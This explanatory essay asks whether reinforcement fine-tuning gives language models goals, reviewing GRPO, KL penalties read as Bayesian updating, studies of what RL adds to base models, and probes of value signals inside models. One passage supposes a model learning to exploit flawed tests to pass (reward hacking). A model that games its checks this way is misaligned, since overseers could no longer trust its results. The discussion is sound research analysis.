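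Feeding a model's outputs back into its training data may not be enough to give it a drive to change the world. In pretraining, the text is fixed before the model predicts it, so training never reinforces an output for making later text easier to predict. Even if a model's writing makes the internet more predictable, the next model learns to predict that writing, and training doesn't reinforce the earlier outputs for causing the change. A drive to change the world would need some process that favours outputs for their effects. Updating a model on users' replies could do this, depending on how developers set up the training.

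For active inference to explain an animal's goals, the animal's predictions would also have to be biased. A hungry animal must in some sense keep expecting to be fed, because otherwise it could reduce its prediction errors by learning to expect hunger. A base model has no such fixed expectation. It predicts feasts in one document and famines in another, so even a drive to fulfil its predictions wouldn't push it towards any particular outcome.

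### Learning from rewards in the prompt

A language model can also adapt its behaviour to its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will often continue with its French translation. Ohmae and Ohmae note that the base model GPT-3 acquired this ability through next-word prediction alone, which surprised even its developers.

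In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn from rewards in the same way. A model attempted a task and received a numerical score for its answer. The next prompt contained the task, as many of the model's earlier attempts as would fit, with their scores, and an instruction to try something new or to improve on the best attempt.

In one task, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3. After 50 attempts per problem, it had solved 90% of the problems. When it made independent attempts and a separate program picked out any correct answer, it solved only 49%. The scores themselves seem to have helped, because performance fell when the researchers replaced them all with zeros.

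Song and colleagues tested whether a model uses the scores only to search through what it already knows. They asked it to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Its versions kept getting closer to the real abstracts over 200 attempts, while other methods soon stopped improving. Since the details weren't in its training data, the scores must have guided it towards at least some of them.

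This is learning from reward in a broad sense, but it disappears when someone clears the prompt, whereas dopamine can produce lasting changes. It also shows that a system can respond to rewards during use without separate training for that task.

Song and colleagues don't show that pretraining alone is enough. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4, and describe none of them as a base model. (The label "Base" in their results means a model with an ordinary prompt.) Training to follow instructions could explain why a model uses the scores to write a better answer. A base model might continue the same prompt as a record of good and bad attempts, and add another bad one.

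## What reinforcement fine-tuning changes in a language model

A language model that improves by reading scores in its prompt loses the improvement once the prompt is gone. Reinforcement fine-tuning makes such changes last by adjusting the model's weights. According to the argument from the brain, this turns a predictor into an agent with goals. But a base model can already imitate goal pursuit, so assessing that claim requires knowing how much of the trained behaviour is new.

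### One training step

A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage.
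4. The procedure adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

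The last step follows the policy gradient:

change in weights = k × average of (advantage × gradient of log π(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, k sets the speed of learning, and the gradient is the direction of weight change that makes y more probable.

Pretraining uses the same gradient without the advantage and applies it to existing text. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.3 and that token came next. In pretraining, the error for that token is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. In fine-tuning, the model generates the token itself, and the 0.7 is multiplied by the advantage, giving +0.53 in one of the right answers above and −0.18 in one of the wrong ones.

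Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer that includes a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely. Training separates the useful tokens from the accidental ones only over many answers. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every answer in a group fails, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems.

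### Where the scores come from

For qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness, the scores usually come from human preferences. People compare pairs of texts, a second model learns to predict which text they will prefer, and its predictions become the scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this second model only approximates what people want, and that a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. People also disagree about which text is better; in two well-known projects, they agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

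In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the model's code against tests. Training a model on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the evidence about what reinforcement fine-tuning adds comes from this kind of training.

Developers also train models in software environments. The model issues a command, reads the result and issues another, perhaps for dozens of turns. At the end, a program checks whether the task succeeded and gives the whole sequence a single score.

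### The penalty for leaving the starting model

If training only maximised the expected score, a fully optimised model would always write the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues explain that this would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. A model rewarded for inoffensive writing could do best by repeating one very inoffensive sentence.

Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

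objective = expected reward − β × KL(π, π0)

π0 is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. The policy that does best on this objective is:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

In words, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

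Suppose the starting model writes the right answer 1% of the time, the right answer gets a reward of 1, every other answer gets 0, and β is 0.2. The right answer's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, which raises it from 0.01 to 1.48. The other answers keep their combined weight of 0.99, so the probability of the right answer rises to 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%.

| Starting probability of the right answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
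|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly 0, so the middle row matters more in practice than the last row. If the starting model gives an answer very rarely, a moderate penalty can keep it rare.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model gives the prior probability of each text, and the reward acts as evidence. In the example, the odds of the right answer start at 1 to 99, the evidence multiplies them by 148, and they end at about 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 60%.

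On this reading, the fine-tuned model is still a predictor. It predicts what a text would look like given that the text scores well on the reward, which doesn't require a goal. Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right way to think about fine-tuning, because maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, while some methods that aim for a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

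*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the mathematics still holds when a model takes a sequence of actions over many turns, but the Bayesian reading explains less about long tasks. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the starting model picks the right one half the time at each. It then completes the task about once in a billion attempts. With β at 0.2, the best penalised policy would still almost never complete it, and β would have to fall to about 0.05 for the policy to succeed about half the time. The model can therefore learn the task only if the penalty is so weak that the reward determines nearly everything the model does. One could still call the result an updated prediction, but the prior would explain little about why the model finishes the task.

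In practice, training also departs from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which restates Korbak's result, notes that explicit penalties often produce much the same result as stopping training early. Some recent training methods omit the penalty.

### A teaching signal without a new module

The advantage in GRPO resembles a reward prediction error. Each is a single number, a reward minus an expected reward, that strengthens or weakens whatever the system has just done. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expectation. But the reward prediction error also includes the value of the next situation, so an animal can learn halfway through a task that things are going better than expected. GRPO has no critic to estimate that value, so its advantage depends on the final score.

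A larger difference is where learning happens. In the brain, dopamine acts especially on connections from the cortex to the striatum, so reward trains a structure that the cortex works with. Reinforcement fine-tuning normally changes the predictor itself and adds no such structure to the finished model.

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes almost every part of the network but leaves many individual weights the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all of the network's weight matrices. In two cases, the researchers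 repeated the training while allowing only those weights to change, and got almost the same model.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format with few significant digits. In that format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded weight.

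In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a measure that accounts for the rounding and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate so that small changes were large enough to register, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also compared five training runs that began from the same model but used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, the runs changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict. Pretraining thus seems to strongly influence which weights change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the changes are in the middle layers, which qualifies Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that they are spread evenly.

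None of these measurements showed anything like a separate reward system inside the model. They also can't show how much the model's behaviour changed, since a small change to some weights could affect behaviour more than a large change to others.

### Problems the base model could already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training with verifiable rewards lets models solve new problems. They gave base models and their trained versions many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

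1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

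A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

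A model at the penalised optimum could still solve the second problem, because the formula raises the probability of every right answer that starts above 0. So the narrowing must come from how training works in practice. Training uses only the answers the model samples, and a weight change that helps with one problem can hurt another. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty when they compared six training methods, but a separate run with a small penalty did even worse with 128 tries.

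Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models, all trained from models that already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Yang divided their gains on physics and mathematics into finishing within the token limit, answering more reliably once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. When the limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from more reliable answers. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Even that figure may be too high, since just 3.5% of the 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved held up when Yang checked them again.

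### When training goes further

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of range to training for too long on problems that the model can already solve. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, their model's score with one try rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, it scored higher than the base model on difficult tests when both had 256 tries.

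The clearest case of a new skill comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues designed new puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for solving them, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training text. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed in all of its 128 tries. Training with all-or-nothing scores failed too, because no answer ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised complete successes only slightly, but it gave later training some successes to reinforce. After they switched back to all-or-nothing scores, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

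A short training run might have stopped before that climb. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an unusually long run, as evidence that models can learn to solve puzzles their base models do badly on. But Yang's 20 models include a later version of ProRL, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing within the token limit. Long training can therefore produce a new skill on some kinds of problems but not others.

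A few worked solutions can have a similar effect to partial credit. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues first used supervised learning on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what their models could solve. This made correct answers possible, and they then applied GRPO to make those answers more common. Success with 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.

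Model size may also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on competition mathematics, a smaller base model overtook its trained version after enough tries, but a 32-billion-weight base model never did. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore a common pattern rather than a fixed limit. In most of the exceptions, the training method rewarded progress on problems where ordinary training would have treated every attempt as a failure.

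### Learning when to use a skill

If a base model already has the skills it needs, training may mainly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild trained models from their base models. They identified 5 to 15 recurring kinds of reasoning in each trained model, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that, when added to the base model, made it reason that way.

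The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which pattern to add. For models trained by reinforcement learning, adding these patterns closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, although it altered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. On school mathematics, a large base model's score rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. Picking the kind of reasoning at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

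The same method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned by copying a stronger model's reasoning. This supports the idea that copying can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly reuses ones it already has. But the trained model supplied the timing throughout, so the base model could not have done as well alone. The method also left unexplained about half of the advantage that the larger models trained by reinforcement learning had on harder mathematics.

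Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model through 13 stages of training to look for new abilities. Its accuracy on a single try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each stage, they also planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well throughout, so training had not given the model a clearer internal sign of error.

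In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. Both results could be right, since Bangera and Gupta tested for one ability in a model that improved by only about three points. A feature could also become linked to reasoning because the model started using something it already represented.

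### From hedging to deciding

Nobody knows exactly what pretraining taught an ordinary model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models on nine million games they had generated themselves. In one type of game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few of these games, the lock has changed and only a hammer opens it. The model sees the same message, "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed.

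If 5% of locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this one has, after k failures of the key:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The chance is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. When only one more attempt remains, switching to the hammer is the better choice once the chance passes 44%. The player in the training games hedged by switching with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gave. The base models learned to do the same almost perfectly, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

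The researchers then trained the models with GRPO, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The models now chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. They moved towards whichever choice was better, even though the key usually earned the reward. They also stopped matching Bayes' rule, because the reward depended on good choices, not accurate beliefs. This is hard to describe as a predictor taking account of new evidence, and fits better with the idea that reward shapes a policy.

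The result changed when the switch was rare in the training games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and the models became less likely to use the hammer than before. The penalised formula would raise the probability of any rewarded action whose initial probability is above 0, but real training can do this only after sampling the action.

Before training, the researchers could estimate how many groups of attempts would include at least one successful switch. Runs with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch, while runs with 10 had about a one in ten chance. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, so the model learns more from many small groups than from a few large ones. The figure of 35 is specific to this small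 world and training recipe, but learning to switch also depended on the number of groups with at least one success in other versions of GRPO and models of other sizes.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had therefore learned something more general from reward than a response to a particular cue. It could still be a habit, such as "when the usual tool fails, try the other one".

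### Longer tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns might take a model beyond what its base model could do. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found evidence that it does. They trained models to write code, use software tools, query databases and cross a grid with hazards. The trained models did better than their base models no matter how many tries both had.

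The trained models were better at recovering from mistakes and carrying on, but they did not choose better actions at every step. When the researchers put a trained model and its base model in the same situation, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model also went on to complete the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when it had only a few turns.

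The base model assigned a fairly high probability to each of the trained model's actions, but not to the whole sequence. On tasks in a command-line environment, the trained model's successful attempts were roughly 10⁹⁹ times more probable under the trained model than under the base model. This number exaggerates how much the behaviour changed, because it depends on the exact wording of every step, and one plan can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Still, if success earns a reward of 1, the penalised formula allows a shift of that size only when β is below about 0.0044, which makes the penalty very weak.

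A base model can imitate both people who recover from a mistake and people who give up. Training on the final outcome makes giving up rarer, because an attempt that stops early gets no reward.

### Whether the reward becomes a goal

Steven Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of a current model's skilled behaviour, and he treats reward training as a small addition. The results for single answers mostly support this view. Yue et al., Yang et al. and Venhoff et al. used quite different methods, and all found that reward training mainly selects among things the starting model can already do.

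Sun and colleagues argue against the general view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills, and their robot puzzles are a good counterexample to it. They don't argue against Byrnes in particular. The results for longer tasks also fit Byrnes's account less well.

Reinforcement fine-tuning could give a model a goal even if it added little skill. If training only stopped a model from giving up on a bug as often as the programmers it imitates, the model would gain very little skill, but it would now keep trying until the test passed. A small change could therefore have a large effect on what the model uses its skills for.

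If reward does give a model a goal, that goal may not be the reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued this in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In Turner's view, reward changes the network, and what the network ends up aiming for depends on which of its internal processes the reward happened to strengthen.

In the policy gradient, the reward is only a number that multiplies the change in the weights, and the model need not represent it. Suppose three models write the same correct proof. One is trying to find a valid proof, one is repeating steps that worked before, and one is trying to get a high score. All three get the same advantage, and training strengthens whatever produced the proof in each. Reward can also shape an animal's behaviour without being its aim, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever out of habit for food it no longer wants.

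Turner's argument does not rule out that a model could come to aim for the score. Suppose the tests for a programming task have a flaw that lets a bad program pass. A model that is trying to score well has a reason to look for the flaw, and if it finds it, training will strengthen whatever led it to the flaw. But as in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' games, training can reinforce exploiting the flaw only after some sampled attempts have done so. Whether a model learns to seek reward may therefore depend on how often it has the chance to exploit such flaws during training.

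Patrick Butlin argues that learning from reward can make a system an agent, and his argument doesn't require the system to want reward or even represent it. It does require the learning to be sensitive to consequences over a whole episode, and by that standard the results from Zhu, Jin and colleagues are good evidence of agency. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average quality of single steps fell by about 0.10, so the training favoured what worked over the episode. The case for agency is weaker for a model that writes one answer and gets one score.

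Butlin and Turner could therefore both be right about the same model. The model would be an agent because training selected its outputs for their consequences, even if it never aimed at the reward. Neither argument shows whether the model works out those consequences when it acts or only repeats what succeeded before. The policy gradient strengthens both processes equally as long as they receive the same scores.

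## Reward and value signals inside language models

We often can't tell from a fine-tuned model's outputs whether it predicted where its steps would lead or only repeated what had succeeded before. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for signals of how well things are going. They have found several, including some they named after dopamine cells.

A reward or value signal inside a language model would show that fine-tuning added a value system only if it were missing from the base model, appeared after fine-tuning, and controlled what the trained model chooses. Most of the signals researchers have found so far fail the first condition, because similar ones exist in models trained only to predict text.

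### Reading a signal and removing it

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next. Researchers often call each of these numbers a neuron, though it has little in common with a brain cell.

Researchers probe a model by recording its hidden state on many examples and training a small predictor, called a probe, to infer something from it, such as whether the model's answer will be right. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden state contains the relevant information. But probing can't show that the model uses that information, just as recordings from dopamine cells couldn't show that dopamine causes learning.

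Ablation tests whether the model depends on a signal. Researchers switch off part of the hidden state, usually by setting some of its numbers to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. This is the closest equivalent to a brain lesion. Steering, in which researchers add to a signal, is more like stimulating cells with a laser. It shows that the signal can change behaviour, but the model might not normally rely on it.

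Ablation, like a brain lesion, can disrupt more than the function being studied. A stroke in the basal ganglia can also cut fibres that only pass nearby, and zeroing a neuron can disrupt calculations unrelated to the signal of interest. An ablation result therefore means little unless removing the same number of other neurons does less harm.

### Neurons that predict a right answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value signals in models solving mathematics problems. A right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the value of an unfinished answer was the probability that the model would finish it correctly. They used temporal difference learning to train a probe to estimate this probability.

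Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how heavily the probe relied on them and discarded the lowest-ranked. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons as with all of them. The researchers call the remaining ones value neurons.

Before a model began to write, its value neurons were only modestly able to predict whether it would solve a problem. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, they rated the first higher 67% of the time on average across four models and two tests, where chance would give 50%. Comparing the lengths of the questions scored 62%, and did better than the value neurons in one of the four models, so some of the early signal may reflect little more than how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 80%.

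To find "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues measured how each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. They had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it was right. If 40% of attempts succeed from the start of a paragraph and 90% from its end, the prediction error is about +0.5. They trained a second probe to estimate these errors from the model's activity during the paragraph, using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

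The activation of one neuron in the fifth layer rose when the model reached a key step and fell when it made a mistake. This example is clearer than the general result, since in one of the models the correlation between estimated and actual errors averaged only 0.28 across all layers.

The dopamine probe's estimates were still useful for choosing reasoning steps. Three models averaged 72.3% on a mathematics test when a program generated four candidates for each step and kept the one the probe rated highest, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random. This shows that the hidden state contains information that could guide reasoning. But because the researchers had connected the probe to the choice of steps, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses that information to guide its reasoning by itself.

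### Switching off the value neurons

Xu and colleagues took a reinforcement fine-tuned model that normally solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems and zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of neurons at random, and neurons that a standard method for shrinking networks rates as important.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without neurons rated important |
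|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Switching off neurons picked by a similar probe that predicted the next token instead of reward made no difference either. Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 barely changed factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the value neurons might therefore be specifically related to reward.

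The contrast between mathematics and facts may have a simpler explanation, because solutions are longer than factual answers. If the damage ruined one token in 500, a 5-token answer would be unaffected 99% of the time, but a 300-token solution only 55% of the time. Damage unrelated to reward could therefore hurt mathematics much more than recall.

Some neurons may also matter because their activations are large. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes how a few very large activations dominate a model's hidden states, and notes that earlier work distinguished the size of such an activation from whether the network depends on it. A probe could favour these neurons even if their main function had nothing to do with value.

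Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2. Zeroing the neurons with the most extreme activity left accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing another type of outlier reduced it to 65.8%, still far above 37.0%. They didn't repeat these controls in layer 5, where accuracy fell almost to zero. They list overlap with large activations as a possible confound, and say that probes trained on different answers might pick different neurons. They describe the ablations as preliminary, and thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but don't report its results.

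Accuracy alone also doesn't show how the model failed. It could have reasoned badly, written nonsense or stopped trying. Only stopping would resemble the patients who lost their drive after basal ganglia damage, many of whom could still reason well. A large fall in mathematics scores looks more like a loss of skill than of drive.

### Signals that predate reward training

Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it with reinforcement learning. They identified the top 1% of value neurons in each model. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of these neurons found in both by the number found in either. The base model scored 0.28 with one trained model and 0.29 with the other, where chance would give 0.005. A score of 0.28 means about 44% of the base model's value neurons were still value neurons after training.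 The two trained models overlapped less with each other (0.24) than either did with the base model.

So reward training did not create these signals from nothing. But Xu and colleagues don't report switching the neurons off in the base model, so that model might contain the information without depending on it.

An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), tested whether prediction errors matter in a model without reward training. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token, to earn as much as possible in a simple game. In each round, the model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose again for a reward. The first choice earned nothing. The prompt recorded earlier rounds, and the model often learned the best choices. A smaller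 version of Llama performed at chance.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a standard reinforcement learning program that they had fitted to the model's choices. When they switched this feature off, the model earned significantly less and behaved less like the program. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make the model behave less like the program.

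This is evidence of control over choice, but the model had never received reward training. Pretraining on text may produce such signals because temporal difference learning is a general way to predict what lies several steps ahead. In another task, Demircan and colleagues showed the model a random walk around a network of places, with no rewards. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with errors in predicting which places would come up later, while no feature had a correlation above 0.18 with surprise at the next place alone. Switching that feature off cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each place had about four neighbours, so even someone who knew the whole map would be right only about 25% of the time.

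Dopamine in rats tracks errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards, so finding prediction errors in a brain or a language model is weak evidence that the system wants anything.

### What maze training changed

Reward training could still change the role of signals that existed before it. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models in mazes whose tiles were emoji without obvious emotional associations, where some tiles were rewarded and others punished. They compared average hidden states to find one direction of activity for reward and another for punishment, and found that the two directions were nearly opposite after training.

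Adding the punishment direction during unrelated tasks made models describe themselves more negatively, express more doubt, refuse more requests and keep going back over their reasoning. Han and colleagues interpret the two directions as the ends of one axis, which estimates how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

The direction Han and colleagues found in trained models had similar effects in models that had not been trained on the maze. They conclude that reward training had linked the maze's tiles to an existing representation of things going well or badly. The effects also largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Even if a signal appeared only after reward training, researchers would therefore need to check whether supervised fine-tuning also produced it before attributing it to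 reward.

Learning the task seems to matter more. In a replication, *functional-wellbeing*, Africa measured the agreement between the two directions on a scale from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, agreement in the later layers was +0.15 early in training and −0.86 after the model had mastered the maze. In a Llama model that never mastered it, agreement was +0.09. Because there was only one Llama run, the difference could also come from the type of model.

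Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested a related direction more strictly. Partway through their maze, a wind carried the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points, regardless of the model's actions. Sometimes a message announced the landing three steps ahead. They subtracted the average hidden state after bad landings from the average after good ones to get a good–bad direction. They repeated every test after training the model on mazes with reinforcement learning.

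| | Before maze training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of what could be predicted about future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect on moves when researchers remove the direction | 2% | 19% |
| Moves changed by adding a natural-sized amount of the direction | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy above chance that carries over from announced to unannounced landings | 24% | 40% |

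In the first row, all the predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in future reward after training, and the direction accounted for 38% of that quarter.

The second row is the most relevant to goal pursuit. The model makes different moves after a good announcement than after a bad one, and the figures show how much this difference shrank when Li and colleagues removed the direction at three layers. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the change with training, because the trained model's moves differed only about half as much to begin with. But the absolute reduction also grew, from 0.004 to 0.022 on a scale where 1 would mean completely different moves. Training made the model depend more on the direction, though about four-fifths of the announcement's effect didn't depend on it at those layers.

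The direction mattered more after training, but steering alone might have suggested the opposite. Before training, adding the direction changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. Yet removing the direction hardly affected the model's response to announcements. After training, the model was more set in its moves, and steering changed fewer of them.

The direction did not depend much on how the environment worded the score. When Li and colleagues fitted it on messages such as "+15" and tested it on sentences saying that the wind had added fifteen points, it kept 87% of its accuracy above chance. It depended far more on what the model had read earlier. Replacing a remembered announcement with its opposite and leaving the rest of the record unchanged slightly more than cancelled the difference between good and bad landings. After maze training, the same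 swap still removed 70% of the difference.

A reward prediction error should also separate good from bad landings best when they are unannounced, because an announced reward is already expected. Before maze training, the signal separated announced landings better, even though the model's input included the score change in both cases. This makes it hard to treat the signal as dopamine-like, or as a simple measure of how good an outcome was.

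These results come mainly from one training run. In a second run, with fewer mazes per update, the model learned less and the direction's share of predictable future reward rose only to 9%. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not start from a base model.

### Predicting success and wanting it

The value of acting for an outcome depends on both how likely the outcome is and how much it is currently worth, as in the devaluation example. These are separate, since a person can be sure of passing an exam and not care about it.

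Xu and colleagues gave every right answer a worth of 1, so an answer's expected value always equaled its probability of being right. Their value neurons could be tracking only that probability. The wind in Li and colleagues' maze nearly reversed this, because the landing was certain and only its worth varied. Their direction is therefore a better candidate for representing worth. But the model couldn't avoid the wind, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model would act to reach a good landing or escape a bad one.

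A model may also represent another agent's values. In another experiment by Demircan and colleagues, Llama predicted the next moves of reinforcement learning programs from their earlier moves and rewards as they learned to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares. Its predictions got worse when the researchers replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones. Some of Llama's features tracked the program's values and prediction errors, and switching off the features that tracked prediction errors also made its predictions worse.

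The reasoning that led Xu and colleagues to expect value neurons doesn't remove this difficulty. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the probabilities of two actions depend on their values:

log(π(a) ÷ π(b)) = (value of a − value of b) ÷ τ

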